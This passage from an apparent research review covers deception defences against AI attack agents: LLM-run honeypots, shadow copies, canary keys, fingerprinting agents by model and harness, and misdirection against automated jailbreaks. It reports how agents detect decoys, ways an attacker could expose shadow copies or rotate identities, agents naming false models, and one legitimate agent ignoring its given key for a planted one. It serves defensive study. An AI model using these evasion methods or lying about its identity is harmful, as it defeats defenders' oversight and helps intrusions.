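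On average, the agents detected 24% of these honeypots. Five models took turns as the honeypot, and the results varied a lot between attackers.

| Attack agent | Average detection rate | Lowest and highest rate across the five honeypot models |
|---|---|---|
| Simple harness with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 3–19% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15% | 4–31% |
| Simple harness with Gemini 3 Flash | 22% | 15–28% |
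| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3 Flash | 49% | 38–60% |

Gemini CLI looks like the best detector, but in one test it also labelled 26% of real applications as honeypots. Skill at breaking into systems didn't guarantee skill at recognising honeypots. Claude Code, the best hacker of the four, exploited 98.8% of the real vulnerable applications under the same warning but recognised only 15% of the honeypots.

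The warning didn't clearly make the agents worse at attacking real applications either. Claude Code's success rate was 92.5% without it, and the other agents showed no consistent change. That differs from Tracebit's finding that warned agents took over fewer accounts, perhaps because these agents faced one small application at a time, with no decoys among the real targets.

Honeypots run by language models were far more convincing than those run by fixed rules, which the agents recognised in the great majority of cases. The model-run honeypots also kept agents busy for longer, receiving 78.5 requests per attack compared with 30.7. Agents that did detect them often cited replies that contradicted earlier ones, which AgentSnare's ledger is meant to prevent. They also cited slow responses. The honeypot models took between 3.3 and 13.7 seconds to answer a typical request, while AgentSnare took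 about 0.16 seconds per command.

More ambitious honeypots were easier to detect. When Vero and colleagues told the honeypot to convince attackers that the application was secure, the average attack grew to 101.9 requests, but detection rose to 45%. When they told it to try prompt injection, detection rose to 50% and the average attack shrank to 49.1 requests. The injections often failed and exposed the honeypot. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the models and harnesses behind attacks, notes that developers increasingly train and build agents to resist injected instructions.

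The low detection rates favour defenders, but the attackers knew only that deception was possible. They had no list of signs to look for, and all of them ran on models much weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra. Rouxii's results on older honeypots suggest that such a list could quickly raise detection rates.

### From shadow honeypots to honey-patches

All these decoys leave the real system within reach, so they protect it only while the attacker prefers them. If the defender moves a detected attacker to a shadow copy, an isolated clone of the real service, protection no longer depends on that preference.

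The idea is more than 20 years old. In *Detecting Targeted Attacks Using Shadow Honeypots*, Anagnostakis, Sidiroglou and colleagues (2005) addressed a problem with anomaly detectors, which look for unusual traffic: a sensitive detector catches more attacks but also flags many legitimate users. They sent flagged requests to a second version of the application, with extra code that could recognise certain memory attacks as they happened. The system undid the effects of any attack and blocked similar requests in future, while harmless requests got a normal answer after a slight delay.

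In the main version of this design, the shadow and the real application shared all their data, so a user the detector flagged by mistake lost nothing, and an attacker couldn't find differences between the data in the two. The design was meant to check requests rather than keep the attacker occupied. Anagnostakis and colleagues warned that an attacker might flood the system with harmless requests that look suspicious, to make the detector less sensitive before the real attack.

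Honey-patches, which date from 2014, try to keep the attacker. A normal security patch makes an attack fail visibly, so the attacker knows to try another machine. A honey-patch fixes the flaw but moves anyone who tries to exploit it into a decoy that behaves as though the flaw were still there. *Experiences with Honey-Patching in Active Cyber Security Education* (Araujo, Shapouri and colleagues) describes how researchers honey-patched Shellshock, a severe flaw in a very common program, within hours of its disclosure in September 2014.

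In April 2015, seven students attacked that honey-patched server in a computer lab, and none realised during the roughly 30-minute exercise that they were inside a decoy. They had little security experience and no reason to expect a decoy, so the result is weak evidence about whether professional attackers would notice.

A honey-patch has an unusually reliable trigger, because legitimate users almost never send an exploit for a known flaw. The real server is also immune to that exploit, so the defender loses nothing if the attacker recognises the decoy. But the design covers only flaws that the defender has already fixed, so it can't protect a server from a flaw that an AI agent discovers during the attack.

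### A shadow copy for AI attackers

Roh and colleagues tried to cover unknown flaws as well. Before any attack, one Claude Opus 4.8 agent reads the application's code and lists up to ten places where an attack seems likely. A second uses the list to design fake pages, fake endpoints and planted passwords. During the attack, a router follows this plan using fixed code rather than a language model.

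The router confirms visitors as attackers if they touch a fake page or endpoint, use a planted password, or send recognisable attack code to one of the predicted places. It sends that request, and all new requests after it, to the shadow copy. For other suspicious behaviour, such as a burst of requests for pages that don't exist, the router marks visitors as suspects but still lets them reach the real application.

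Roh and colleagues tested the defence on all 40 critical CVE-Bench tasks and on 20 new tasks that they had not used to design it. They ran ARTEX with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from the family that criminals often use with ARTEX.

| Attacker and tasks | Real target compromised, no defence | Real target compromised, with defence | Exploit worked on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
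| ARTEX, same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 12 |

Nine of ARTEX's 40 defended tasks had no valid run, mostly because the agent used a forbidden web tool. None of the recorded invalid runs compromised the real target either. Across both sets of tasks, 30 that ARTEX had compromised without a defence also had a valid defended run. ARTEX compromised none of these 30 when they were defended, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 11.6% at the 95% confidence level. The same calculation for AgentSnare's 29 exploitable pairs gives about 12%, so neither result shows that the protection is complete.

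The last column of the table shows how the defence worked. ARTEX still found flaws and wrote working exploits, but it used them on the copy. The defence didn't need to make ARTEX less competent or tempt it away from the real flaw.

The router usually confirmed ARTEX quickly, after a median of six requests and 27 seconds on the CVE-Bench tasks and five requests and 20 seconds on the new ones. In two of the 31 valid CVE-Bench runs, a few requests carrying attack code reached the real application before the router confirmed ARTEX, but none succeeded. In another run, ARTEX sent 31,409 requests to a nonexistent upload address before it opened a decoy page and the router confirmed it.

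The planning agent predicted the vulnerable part of the application in only 22 of 39 CVE-Bench plans. In the six cases where it missed a flaw that ARTEX had exploited without a defence, the router still caught ARTEX because ARTEX touched a decoy or attacked another predicted place first. A more capable attacker may make fewer of these stray requests before reaching the flaw. Claude Opus 4.8 got through on five tasks, even though Roh and colleagues had used that model and those tasks to develop the defence. They have no run-by-run router records for Opus, so they can't show whether it got through because it made fewer stray requests.

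Roh and colleagues also tested an augmented version in which another Opus 4.8 agent added new decoys to the copy during the attack, and the router had extra rules for confirming suspects. Opus succeeded once against this version, compared with five times against the basic one, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.22). Against ARTEX, neither version allowed any compromises, and exploits worked on the copy in 26 of 51 comparable runs with the basic version and 29 with the augmented one. Once the router had moved the attacker, adapting the decoys added little measurable benefit.

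### Planted secrets in ARTEX's reports

The copy can also mislead the person running the attack. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks across both versions of the defence. In 20 of those cases it had no working exploit, so the false finding came entirely from a decoy.

ARTEX did sometimes check what it found. In one run, it noticed that a debugging page always returned the same secret, even when asked to connect to a closed port, and concluded that the page couldn't be trusted. In seven runs, it recorded a planted secret but questioned it. But in five others, it identified one item as a decoy and still reported another planted secret as genuine. In one of those five, it correctly dismissed a leaked administrator password because the login failed, then reported a secret key from the same file as genuine.

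This resembles the recognition-action gap in the questionnaire. However, the reports don't show the order in which ARTEX found the items, so it may have copied the key into its findings before it had reason to doubt the file.

Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 defended runs. However, Roh and colleagues had asked it to note any decoys it saw, and recorded its answers differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a better model. Still, defenders shouldn't count on strong agents sending false reports to their operators. Even with ARTEX, an operator who tests each finding before using it would discover the fakes, though testing a honeytoken could alert the defender.

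### Blocking, new identities and attacks before detection

Roh and colleagues showed that redirecting attackers to a shadow copy works better than no defence, but they did not compare it with blocking the same visitors at the same moment. A router that can recognise an attacker after six requests could instead stop answering, and an error page might have kept the real application just as safe.

Diverting an attacking agent to a shadow copy could well protect a system better than blocking it. A block immediately reveals that the agent has been detected, and the agent can return from a new address. On a shadow copy, its exploits still work, so it may keep going, which gives the defender time to respond and a record of its methods. In the test on new tasks, ARTEX typically continued for almost 25 minutes after the router had confirmed it as an attacker, until its time ran out. An experiment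 with agents that change address whenever they are blocked would show how large this advantage is.

A cautious attacker could change identity without waiting to be blocked. In the experiment, all of an attacker's requests arrived through a single channel, so the router never had to work out who sent each one. On the internet, it would have to identify visitors by something like an address or a login session, and an attacker with many addresses could appear as a new visitor every few requests.

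How much a new identity helps the attacker depends on the defender's plan. If the plan covers the vulnerable part of the application, the router sends recognisable attack code aimed there to the copy, even on a visitor's first request, so a new identity doesn't help. If the plan misses that part, as 17 of the 39 CVE-Bench plans did, the defence relies on an earlier mistake by the attacker under the same identity. An agent could then explore noisily from one address and send the finished exploit from another, and the router would treat the exploit as a new visitor's first request.

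An attacker with two identities could also test for a shadow copy. It could post a harmless comment from a clean address, then look for the comment from the address it had used to probe for flaws. Because the copy has its own storage, the comment would be missing. The shadow honeypots of 2005 shared their data with the real application, so this test wouldn't have exposed them, but sharing data is much riskier when the attacker is free to damage the copy.

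Roh and colleagues' first version also had simpler signs that it was a decoy. Links to its decoy pages carried a label containing the word "artex", which appeared in the records of 40 of the 58 runs. In seven runs across both versions, an agent that had taken over the copy could see a name that distinguished the copy from the real system, though no report suggests that ARTEX realised it was in a copy. These mistakes are easy to fix, and the augmented version already replaces the label. But an attacker trained against the system would learn to look for any remaining signs.

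Stronger detection would close some of these gaps but harm ordinary users. In the 2005 design, a legitimate user flagged by mistake still got a correct answer, but in this one, a customer whom the router wrongly confirms as an attacker stays on the copy, where a new order or message would never reach the company. An automated visitor that followed ordinary links was never confirmed in 117 runs, but it didn't log in, search or upload anything. A defender who wants to catch attackers on their first request will need much better evidence that real customers won't end up on the copy.

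## Decoys used as alarms, and what they add to ordinary hardening

A decoy used as an alarm works if the attacker makes a single mistake, whatever the attacker believes afterwards, while a shadow copy has to hold the attacker's interest for as long as the defender wants to keep the attacker there.

This makes the decoy much easier to build, because a planted password doesn't need a consistent fake environment behind it or further leads to follow. It also catches agents that recognise a trap and touch it anyway, as models often did in the questionnaire.

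But an alarm doesn't stop anyone. The intrusion continues until a person or a program does something about it.

### The chance of avoiding every decoy

Suppose a share *d* of the assets an attacker tries are decoys, and the attacker avoids each decoy with probability *r*. Each try then sets off an alarm with probability *d*(1 − *r*), so the chance of trying *k* assets without an alarm is

(1 − *d*(1 − *r*))^*k*.

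The table shows this chance when one in five of the assets tried is a decoy (*d* = 0.2).

| Chance of avoiding each decoy | 3 tries | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 59% | 17% | Almost 0% |
| 97% | 98% | 94% | 55% |

The illustrative rates of 19% and 97% come from the Rouxii experiment. They measure how often agents recognised well-known honeypots without and with a list of fingerprints, not how often agents avoided them. If probing a honeypot to recognise it also sets off its alarm, *r* is effectively zero, and the chance of ten tries without an alarm falls to 11%.

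Needing fewer tries helps even an attacker that is bad at spotting decoys. At the lower rate, an agent that reaches its goal in three tries instead of ten raises its chance of staying undetected from 17% to 59%. More capable models may gain this advantage just by wasting fewer tries, without learning anything about deception. But in a very thorough search of 100 tries, even an agent that avoids 97% of decoys has a 45% chance of setting off an alarm.

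The formula assumes that the tries are independent, which may not be true. Suppose all the decoys are of one kind, and there is a 97% chance that the attacker can recognise them. An attacker who can will avoid every one, so the chance of 100 tries without an alarm is about 97% instead of 55%. Against a well-informed attacker, a second kind of decoy is therefore worth more than extra copies of the first.

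If planted passwords look exactly like real ones, an agent that acts cautiously is slower but no less likely to set off an alarm on its next attempt. Its risk then depends on how many working passwords it needs. If a fifth of the passwords are planted and all the others work, the agent has an 80% chance of getting one working password without an alarm, but only a 51% chance of getting three.

The tools criminals use now probe widely. The FBI reports ARTEX operations that made more than 500 requests to guessed web addresses and listed over 110,000 entries in a company's directory of users and machines. An agent that works this way has many chances to touch a decoy, although listing an entry isn't the same as using it.

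Tracebit tested this with AntiFox, a modified copy of ARTEX, in its simulated AWS account. According to Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*, the agents touched a canary in all 59 runs. The median time to first touch was between about one and a half and four minutes for five of the six models, and more than 12 minutes for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra may have made fewer stray moves than the other models, or just worked more slowly.

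No misses in 59 runs is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%. Tracebit also decided how many canaries to plant and where. A firm with fewer or worse-placed canaries would miss more.

### Bait in the place of a real leak

The share *d* is a proportion of the assets an attacker tries, not of all the assets on the network. A firm can plant hundreds of decoys and still catch nobody if intruders reach their goal without trying any of them.

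In the first experiment in *Optional Traps*, the agent found a real key and ignored every decoy. Ghifiardi built a small web service that held protected records and had a debugging page that leaked the key to them. One decoy was a backup file containing a planted key. Another was an outdated internal interface listed in the site's documentation. This interface stayed fixed in one session and kept producing new leads in another. The agent exported the records in about a minute both times, so the new leads made no difference.

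The agent ran on a model with 9.7 billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards, and each version had only one session. In a third session, with no decoys, the same model found the key but requested the records from the wrong addresses until time ran out. The experiment shows that an agent can get past decoys, but it does not measure how often this happens.

Ghifiardi replaced the leaked key with a planted one, which put the bait exactly where an agent would look for a way in. This raised *d* in the formula from almost zero to almost one.

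Any defender who fixes a leak can do the same by returning a canary from the old address instead of an error. Attackers' habits also show where to put bait. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a thief whose script asked servers for a long list of files, including the settings files of several AI coding tools, the usual file for AWS keys, and ".env". A key planted in one of those files is where anyone using a similar list would look.

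Decoy alarms work less well against an intruder with a new method. Defenders can't place a decoy in front of a flaw they haven't found, and the Astra models worked out their own way into Zero Energy. But such an intruder will usually still look for passwords once inside, so passwords planted deep in the network will probably stay useful for longer than a decoy at the entrance.

### Hardening with and without a canary

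Experiments often compare a system with decoys to one with no defence, so decoys can get credit for stopping an attack that an ordinary repair would also have stopped. Ghifiardi added the missing comparison, a system with the leak repaired and no decoys. Each version faced the same agent in 20 sessions.

| Version | What the debugging page returned | Sessions with records exported | Sessions with the attacker cut off |
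|---|---|---|---|
| Leak left open | The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardening alone | An error | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardening and a canary | A planted key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Hardening alone prevented every theft. Adding the canary let the system identify the attacker and block it for 15 minutes. In the one session where this failed, the agent read the bait but tried a key that the system didn't recognise, then kept requesting a nonexistent page until it ran out of turns.

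A defender who has to choose should therefore repair a known leak before planting decoys around it. The FBI gives similar advice in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). It reports that AI-driven attacks quickly chain together several minor misconfigurations, and recommends first removing those on a path to critical systems.

The experiment is much weaker evidence that decoys can't prevent thefts. With the leak closed, the agent had no other known way to reach the records, so there were no thefts left for a decoy to prevent. But real networks have flaws that their owners haven't found or haven't had time to fix. A better test of prevention would leave a second, harder flaw open and count how often the canary got the agent cut off before it reached that flaw.

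The numbers also come from one small target and a small model, with four billion parameters. The agent could make at most eight requests per session, and its instructions told it which addresses to search and where the records were, so it had very little to discover. Even for this agent, no thefts in 20 sessions is compatible with a true theft rate of up to 16%. A frontier model might trigger a decoy less often, or do more damage before triggering one.

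### What the alarm has to trigger

An alarm prevents harm only if the response takes effect before the attacker reaches its goal. In Tracebit's AntiFox test, agents running on GPT-5.6 Cyber first touched a canary after a median of 1 minute 31 seconds. The one successful run with that model reached its objective after 12 minutes 22 seconds, which would have left a security team roughly 11 minutes to notice the alert, believe it and act. Agents running on GLM-5.3 succeeded more often, in five of nine runs, but typically took 48 minutes.

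These times overstate the defender's advantage because the account also contained traps designed to slow the agents down. Across all six models, agents reached an objective in 11 of 59 runs with the traps, compared with 58 of 60 without them. The alarms don't explain this improvement, since a canary also recorded the agent in each of the 11 successful runs, and an alert doesn't stop an agent unless something acts on it.

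Defenders may have even less time in real intrusions. Tracebit cites Google's finding that one attacker went from a first compromised account to deep access in about four hours, and in one case in 15 minutes. The FBI notes that ARTEX is noisy enough that it may trigger alerts, but moves so fast that defenders have little time to coordinate a response. The agency's December notice therefore recommends that systems automatically revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected machines, and that staff review the case afterwards.

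Ghifiardi measured how quickly a decoy's alert can block an attacker. On Google's cloud service, a scripted attacker started with a valid key to the records, as if it had stolen one, and then logged in to OpenCanary, an open-source honeypot. The honeypot's alert caused a gateway in front of the records to block the attacker, even though its key still worked. The gateway refused the attacker's next request within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login. All 100 requests from a legitimate client succeeded.

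This is one measurement in a tiny system, but it shows an alarm stopping an attacker after ordinary access control had failed. It also suggests that computers can respond fast enough, though deciding what to cut off is harder.

One response to a decoy's alarm is to block the intruder's network address. Schoenhentz (2026), in *We asked an AI to attack an Active Directory lab*, describes the security firm Trapster's demonstration of its own honeypot. An AI agent attacked a deliberately vulnerable company network, and a firewall connected to the honeypot blocked the agent's address on its first scan. However, an intruder who controls a second machine can continue from there. In the theft that hrbrmstr investigated, the attempt on the last day to use a stolen key came from a machine that had never contacted the honeypots, so blocking the address that took the key would not have stopped it.

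Another option is to block an account or key, but this can fail against a team of agents such as ARTEX. Ghifiardi ran teams in which each agent had its own identity. In one run, three of the five attacking agents used the planted key and lost access 39 to 59 seconds after receiving it. The gateway refused 58 more requests from them, but the other two agents could continue. Neither stole anything, but this may have been luck, because every request for the records in that run went to the wrong address. To stop a whole team, a defender has to work out which identities belong together or isolate whatever machine they share.

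An intruder could also abuse an automatic response by forging alerts to get the company's own staff or systems blocked. Ghifiardi's gateway accepted alerts only from the honeypot's address. It rejected forged alerts and alerts that were repeated or more than 30 seconds old, and it ignored what visitors claimed about their addresses. But those checks wouldn't help if an intruder tricked an employee into opening a decoy page, because the resulting alert would be genuine.

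### A legitimate agent that took the bait

Automatic blocking is safe only if legitimate users almost never touch decoys. People generally have no reason to open a hidden debugging page and try a key they find there, but a company's own AI agents might do it anyway.

In one of Ghifiardi's team experiments, a legitimate agent running on the same four-billion-parameter model as the attackers had the correct key in its instructions. It opened the debugging page, used the planted key it found there instead, and lost its access. In another run, a legitimate agent on the 9.7-billion-parameter model saw the planted key but didn't use it.

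Two runs can't establish how common this mistake is, and larger models may follow their instructions more closely. But even a rare mistake matters if a company runs many agents. Suppose a company's agents carry out 1,000 tasks a day and use a planted key in one of them. The company will get about 30 false alarms a month. If it also has one real intrusion a month, about 97% of its alarms will be false, and staff will learn to ignore them.

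Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of bait as strong but not conclusive evidence, and choosing a narrow response that is easy to reverse, like the 15-minute block. But a patient attacker can wait 15 minutes, so somebody has to review the case before the block ends. A firm could also tell its own agents which keys to avoid, but an intruder who read those instructions would have a list of the canaries.

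### Identifying the model and harness

A simple alert shows that somebody touched a decoy, but not which AI system, if any, was behind it. Knowing the system could help a defender choose a response. For example, text that makes a Western model refuse may have no effect on a Chinese one, and several of the traps for ARTEX depend on how that harness handles files.

*Say Shibboleth* describes decoy services that collect this information by offering something valuable in exchange. One imitates a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to tools. The server accepts a connection only if the visitor names its model, as if this were a normal technical requirement. It then requires several short pieces of writing, such as an operator's log entry, before it releases a set of passwords.

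Agents often give a false name, usually that of an old model. One agent running on Grok 4.6 gave 41 different names in 123 attempts to connect, not counting variations in spelling, date or vendor prefix. The researchers compiled a list of common false names, which the server refuses. The first plausible name that wasn't on the list identified the right model in 89% of runs across three decoy services.

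When an agent gives no usable name, a program compares its writing with samples from known models. On its own, this method identified the model correctly in only 45% of runs on the MCP server and 54% on a second service. Combined with the names agents gave, it picked the right one of 15 models in 90–92% of runs. The result was almost the same when the program had no samples from the attacker's harness.

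A decoy can help identify which harness an agent is using, because harnesses behave differently. Some hide part of a password before showing it to the model, so a decoy can leak three passwords in different formats and record which one the agent uses. The same decoy delays one reply for 150 seconds to see when the harness gives up. These tests identified the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs.

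An attacker who knows the design can tell the agent to give a false name. When the researchers did this with six models, the share of runs in which the agent gave the correct name fell from 95% to 8%. The agents' writing still identified the model 77% of the time, compared with 81% without the instruction, but the instruction concerned only the name. An attacker could also have a second model rewrite everything the agent submits, which would probably make the writing much less useful for identifying the model.

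The researchers also compared their method with prompt injection. The MCP server got the agent's true model name in 14 of 15 runs, while planted instructions to reveal it failed in all 30 runs. Every agent recognised the planted text as an injection, and many then called the machine a honeypot or trap. No agent treated the server's request as hostile during the attack. As with bait and error messages, a plausible obstacle between the agent and something valuable worked on models that resist direct manipulation.

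This kind of decoy has to be more convincing than a plain alarm, because the agent must think the reward is worth producing several pieces of writing. The researchers expect each trap to lose its effect as it becomes publicly known. They therefore built a system in which Claude Opus 5 designs traps, tests them on attack agents and asks those agents afterwards whether they suspected a honeypot. The system's success against the next generation of models will depend on how well the designing model keeps up with the attacking ones.

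### Real attackers caught by decoys

Some decoys have already caught real AI attackers. A small, early deployment of the *Say Shibboleth* traps recorded several attack attempts, including one by an agent that identified itself as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness. The researchers had tested neither the model nor the harness, so they could not have identified the agent from their list of known writing styles, but they could identify it from the name it gave.

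The most detailed case comes from MadPot, Amazon's worldwide network of tens of thousands of decoys. Faisal (2026), in *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*, reports that one decoy posed as an MCP server with tools that seemed to return cloud passwords and run commands. The attacker chose the password tool 348 milliseconds after reading the tools' descriptions. Within ten seconds it had tested the fake passwords and opened a second connection. It then took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error, including some to keep its access and map the victim's cloud storage and user accounts.

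AWS attributes the attack to an AI agent working with almost no human help. The attacker's first choice was fast for a language model, so it may have come from a prewritten rule. Attacks like this could become common, since attempts to attack AI systems recorded by MadPot rose by about 800% in six months (Boero, 2026, *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS*).

Ordinary scripts can use planted keys just as quickly. The thief hrbrmstr investigated took 53 planted AWS keys over six days in August and September 2026. Each time, the thief tried to use them within ten seconds on the cheapest AI model on Amazon's Bedrock service. The evidence points to a single script rather than an AI agent. This matters little to the defender, because an alarm on a planted key works the same way for both, and a person can't respond to either within ten seconds.

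All these decoys were placed on the open internet, with no working company behind them. They show that real attackers use planted keys, and how soon, but not how often a decoy inside a company's network gives its owner time to stop a break-in. Cases where one did are much harder to find.

Misses are harder still to document, because an intruder who avoids every decoy sets off no alert. In one ARTEX intrusion that Google investigated, the agent produced 240 log events while trying to gain control of the server from a database, according to Tracebit. In another, the agent used an application's notification feature to email more than 1,300 people inside the company. It isn't clear whether either company had any decoys. Incident reports would be far more useful if they stated how many decoys the victim had, where they were, and when the intruder first touched one.

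## What deception costs defenders and what checking costs attackers

An attacker who spends enough time and money can expose most decoys. How long a decoy stays useful therefore depends on how much time and money attackers need to expose it, compared with how much defenders need to run it. A fake that takes a minute to make and an hour to check can remain worthwhile even after every attacker knows such fakes exist.

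### A game of disguise and testing

Game theorists call this kind of contest a signalling game, in which one player knows something the other doesn't and chooses what the other sees. The defender knows which machines are decoys and decides how each machine looks. The attacker sees only the appearance, estimates the chance that the machine is fake, and then attacks it, leaves it alone or spends resources testing it.

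An attacker can identify decoys that look different from real machines. If the defender disguises them so that all the machines look alike, the attacker can only guess from the overall share of decoys.

Suppose a real machine is worth $10 to the attacker, attacking a decoy costs $10 in lost tools and access, and a perfectly reliable test costs $2. All the machines look alike. The table gives the attacker's average gain per machine.

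| Share of decoys | Attack without testing | Test, then attack only if real | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $8 | $7 | Attack |
| 30% | $4 | $5 | Test |
| 50% | $0 | $3 | Test |
| 90% | −$8 | −$1 | Leave |

Testing wastes money when nearly all the machines are real, and when nearly all are decoys, the tests needed to find a real one cost more than it is worth, even if each test is cheap. Let *p* be the share of decoys, *B* the value of a real machine, *C* the cost of attacking a decoy and *T* the cost of a test. Testing beats attacking blindly when *p* × *C* > *T*, and it beats leaving when (1 − *p*) × *B* > *T*. In the example, both conditions hold when between 20% and 80% of the machines are decoys. If the test costs more than *BC* / (*B* + *C*), which is $5 here, it is never worth running.

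A less reliable test is worth less to the attacker. If half the machines are decoys and the $2 test misclassifies 30% of the decoys and 30% of the real machines, the attacker's average gain per machine falls from $3 to zero. The warned agent that Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested fell for only 1% of traps but rejected 94% of harmless material. With those error rates, an attacker would make about 25 cents per machine even if the test were free.

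*When AI Meets AI* (Li, 2026) describes more elaborate models of this contest. In one, by Anwar, Kamhoua and Leslie, the attacker knows only part of the network's state. In another, by Florea and Craus, the defender commits to a plan and the attacker responds to it. Li argues that existing models assume an attacker who works by hand, and proposes one in which both players are AI agents that learn about each other. If an attacker avoids a crude honeypot, for example, the defender should think it more likely that the attacker is advanced. The paper is a research proposal with no results yet, and Li hasn't settled the payoff formulas.

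### When disguise stops paying

Once the attacker buys a perfect test, they find and attack every real machine. The disguise only adds $2 to the cost of examining each machine.

The defender can respond by adding decoys until testing isn't worthwhile either. This takes more than *B*/*T* − 1 decoys for each real machine, which means more than four when the test costs $2 and more than 49 when it costs 20 cents.

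Suppose each decoy costs the defender 50 cents and a break-in costs $10. The defender can afford at most 20 decoys per real machine, which is enough to discourage attackers from testing machines only if each test costs them more than about 48 cents. If tests cost less than that, discouraging them would take more decoys, which would cost the defender more than the break-in they prevent.

All this assumes that the attacker can test a machine without anyone noticing. If contact with a decoy sets off an alarm that costs the attacker $10, testing is always worse than attacking blindly, because the attacker loses $10 on every decoy either way and also pays for the test. A honeypot that no employee has a reason to contact therefore keeps its value however cheap the test becomes, provided that the alarm causes the attacker a real loss.

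### Fake successes and the cost of checking them

A defender can also give the attacker more to check by producing many false successes. In *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, Soosahabi and Namsani (2026) worked out how much this helps against automated jailbreaks, which are attempts to get an AI system to produce something its rules forbid. In these attacks, the attacker sends many prompts, has a second model judge which replies look successful, and checks a few of those by hand.

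A defence that blocks suspicious requests usually replies with a recognisable refusal, which the attacker's judge can easily discard. If the defence misses 5% of harmful replies and the judge recognises every real success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 99.4% chance of at least one success, and the chance approaches 100% with more attempts.

Soosahabi and Namsani propose replacing the refusal with a harmless reply that looks cooperative. Suppose the judge mistakes half of these replies for successes. Out of 1,000 attempts, the attacker then gets 50 real successes and 475 fakes, so a candidate the judge approves has a 9.5% chance of being real. An attacker who can check one candidate succeeds at most 9.5% of the time, no matter how many prompts it sends.

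The limit rises quickly with the number of checks, from about 63% with ten to above 99% with 50. In this example, misdirection makes the attacker check between ten and eleven candidates for each real success. That is a strong defence if an expert needs an hour for each check, but it is weak if a program can do the check in a second.

The experiments tested three attack tools, each with 50 harmful goals and two target models. With blocking, GPTFuzz had confirmed successes on 20% of goals for both models. With misdirection, it had none on one model and 2% on the other. It also stopped much earlier, after fewer than seven rounds on average, because its judge counted a fake as a success. An attacker can make the judge stricter, but it will then also reject some real successes.

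Soosahabi and Namsani exclude cases where the attacker can verify every attempt directly and with little effort, such as obtaining a key. That rules out much of what an intruder does on a network, since a password either works or doesn't. However, trying a planted password sets off an alarm, so even a check that takes almost no computing can expose the intruder. The analysis applies better to goals that require judgement, such as deciding whether stolen customer records are genuine.

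### What the systems cost to run

Using AI models to plan decoys is already cheap. Roh and colleagues spent a median of $2.02 to $2.40 per application, depending on the experiment, to have models read the code and plan the decoys, which took 7 to 16 minutes. A firm that redid the plans for 100 applications every week would pay about $12,500 a year at the higher price.

In the augmented version, the agent that added decoys during an attack cost another $1.76 to $1.92 per attacked run. It brought little measurable benefit, so the defender can leave it out. The isolated copy of each application is probably a larger expense, because it needs its own servers and storage. On the attacker's side, ARTEX read a median of 9 to 14 million tokens per run, although most were repeated input, which providers usually charge less for.

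AgentSnare builds its decoys during the attack, so its running costs depend on how many attackers turn up. Wang and colleagues estimate that trapping one agent uses about 134,000 tokens, which would cost $0.72 to $3.61 with a frontier model and up to $0.36 with a light commercial model. Their own small model runs on a single graphics card and has no per-token charge.

The local card can cost more than renting, because the defender pays for it whether or not anyone attacks. If it cost $7,000, that would buy about 1,900 rented sessions at $3.61 each, or more than 19,000 with a light model. Renting is therefore cheaper for a small firm that traps a few agents a year. But an attacker who recognises a rented decoy can run up its owner's bill. Wang and colleagues put the cost of 32 simultaneous sessions at up to $485 an hour, which comes to more than $11,000 a day. A local card or a spending cap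 would limit that expense, but a decoy that stops answering when it reaches its cap reveals that it is a decoy.

Vero and colleagues measured both sides' costs in the Honeyval tests, in which language models imitated small web applications. Running the attacker cost 3.5 times as much as running the honeypot on average, but the ratio varied a lot with the models used. The table gives this ratio for two attackers that used the same simple harness.

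| Model running the honeypot | Attacker on Gemini 3 Flash | Attacker on Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.28 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.55 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 1.2 | 3.2 |

The defender can therefore end up spending more than the attacker by choosing a more expensive model. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the honeypot and Gemini 3 Flash as the attacker, the defender paid more than three times as much. An attacking agent can also write one script that sends dozens of requests, while the honeypot must call its model for each request and reread the whole conversation every time. Vero and colleagues expect that storing and reusing replies would cut this cost. When they tried it, the replies became easier to recognise as fake, and one agent's detection rate rose from 38% to 59%.

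Even a favourable cost ratio matters little when most runs cost each side less than about a dollar. An attacker who loses 90 cents to a honeypot that cost the defender 26 cents won't give up hacking over the loss, and a criminal who pays with a stolen account doesn't lose even that. Lost time and the risk of setting off an alarm matter more to the attacker.

### What happens as AI gets cheaper

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling by a factor of about 13 a year. Attackers and defenders both benefit, but not necessarily equally.

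Decoys meant to drain the attacker's budget lose the most effectiveness as token prices fall. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser reports in *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?* (2026) that the US Army is pursuing "agentic deception" partly so that AI attackers use up their tokens on less important parts of its network. If prices keep falling at this rate, a trap that wastes $40 worth of tokens today will waste about $3 worth in a year and 24 cents' worth in two years. Attackers may spend the savings on better models, but they would then have more capable agents.

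For disguise, the result depends on how much of each side's cost is computing. Suppose the cost of the $2 test from the earlier example is all computing and falls to about 15 cents in a year. The defender then needs 64 decoys per real machine instead of four. If the cost of the decoys is also all computing, the defender keeps up, because each decoy falls from 50 cents to just under 4 cents and the total rises only from $2 to about $2.50.

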